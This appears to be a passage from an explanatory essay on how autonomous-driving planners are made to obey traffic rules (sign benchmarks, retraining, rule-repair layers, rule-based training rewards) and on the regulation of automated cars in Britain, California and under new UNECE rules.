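Eight standard planners passed between 2.9% and 9.0% of the tests. CaRL did worst on the combined test but reached its destination most often, in 73.7% of runs, so a tester who looked only at arrivals would have picked it. The low scores are not very surprising, because nobody had given these planners explicit traffic rules.

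The researchers then tried two remedies:

| Planner | Change | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT-2 | Added sign information and retrained on examples of correct driving | 5.9% | 72.3% |
| CaRL | Added hand-written limits on its actions near signs | 2.9% | 80.0% |

After retraining, PlanT-2 broke the sign's rule in only 3.4% of runs. In most of its other failures, it obeyed the sign but didn't reach the destination. When Smirnova and colleagues hid the identity of the signs in a smaller test, its score fell from 72.8% to 15.4%, so it had learned to use that information. This is good evidence that a learned planner can follow rules that its original training neglected, at least when retraining includes enough examples of each rule.

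CaRL's result suggests that the rule can sit outside the network. The added limits could, for example, brake the car hard before a stop line, whatever the network had planned. Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*. Their software checks a planned path against formal traffic rules and, where possible, repairs the path instead of planning a new one. They tested it in simulators and on a real car. An engineer can inspect such a layer even if nobody understands the planner beneath it.

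The planners in *TrafficSignBench* received the signs as data, so they couldn't misread them. Each scenario tested mainly one rule, whereas *DriveCombo* (2026) tests how well language models that also process images reason about several traffic rules at once.

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) puts the rules into the training reward instead. The checks covered three parts of the UK Highway Code: safe speed, following distance and priority for vulnerable road users. An action earned 1 point for each rule it satisfied and lost 1 for each it broke. The reward averaged these scores over only the rules that applied, so a model gained nothing from the absence of pedestrians. The best model passed 97.6% of the checks, up from 92.9%, and had no observed violations of the priority rule.

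Failures fell by about two-thirds, but this was measured on recorded simulator data, without the model driving a car. The checks also relied on a separate vision model's description of each scene, so if that model missed a pedestrian, a failure to yield would not count as a violation.

The reward also averages the rule scores instead of ranking the rules. An action that keeps a safe speed and distance but fails to yield to a pedestrian passes two rules and fails one, so it averages +0.33 before a small bonus. Full compliance scores more, so training still favours yielding. But the reward includes a penalty for departing from the expert's action, and if yielding departs far enough from that action, the penalty could outweigh the points lost by not yielding. A developer who wanted a ranking would first compare actions on whether they yield, and only then on speed, distance and imitation of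 the expert.

### What the law requires

The traffic duties in this history apply however rarely the situation arises. Texas drivers must wait for a school bus with its signals on even if they meet only one in their lives, and the Highway Code's rule on stop signs is just as unconditional. The laws on approving automated cars are less strict, because regulators have to decide how much evidence of compliance is enough.

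Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Such a driver would stop for a school bus even if she had never seen one before, so the standard suits rare situations well. But under the Act, a car also counts as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. Duties that seldom apply will hardly affect that risk if regulators measure it per mile, but will keep their force if it is measured per encounter. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but it needs further regulations, and in 2025 the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

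California police could not easily ticket a car without a driver. Since July 1, 2026, an officer who sees an alleged violation may issue a notice to the manufacturer, as the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains. The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't fix the problem, the agency may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026). KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that repeated or severe violations may lead to progressively stronger measures. One violation is therefore enough for a notice, while frequency and severity affect the penalty.

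For cars, the same rules require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to offer a commercial service. A situation that arises once in a million miles has only about a 10% chance of occurring in those 100,000 miles. For such situations, regulators have to rely on the safety case, which the California DMV also requires.

The United Nations has also chosen the safety case. On June 24, 2026, its forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must run a safety management system and show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk. The rules come in two texts, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, because countries belong to different treaties.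 The Global Technical Regulation also requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, then monitoring of cars in use, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). New UN Regulations usually take effect at least six months after adoption, so this one is unlikely to apply before 2027.

The draft does not prescribe a single performance metric, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore include a ranked stop-sign rule in its safety case, with evidence of how the car behaves each time the rule applies. The manufacturer could also argue from a low overall rate of harm, but an assessor would then have to look for problems that are hard to see in that rate.
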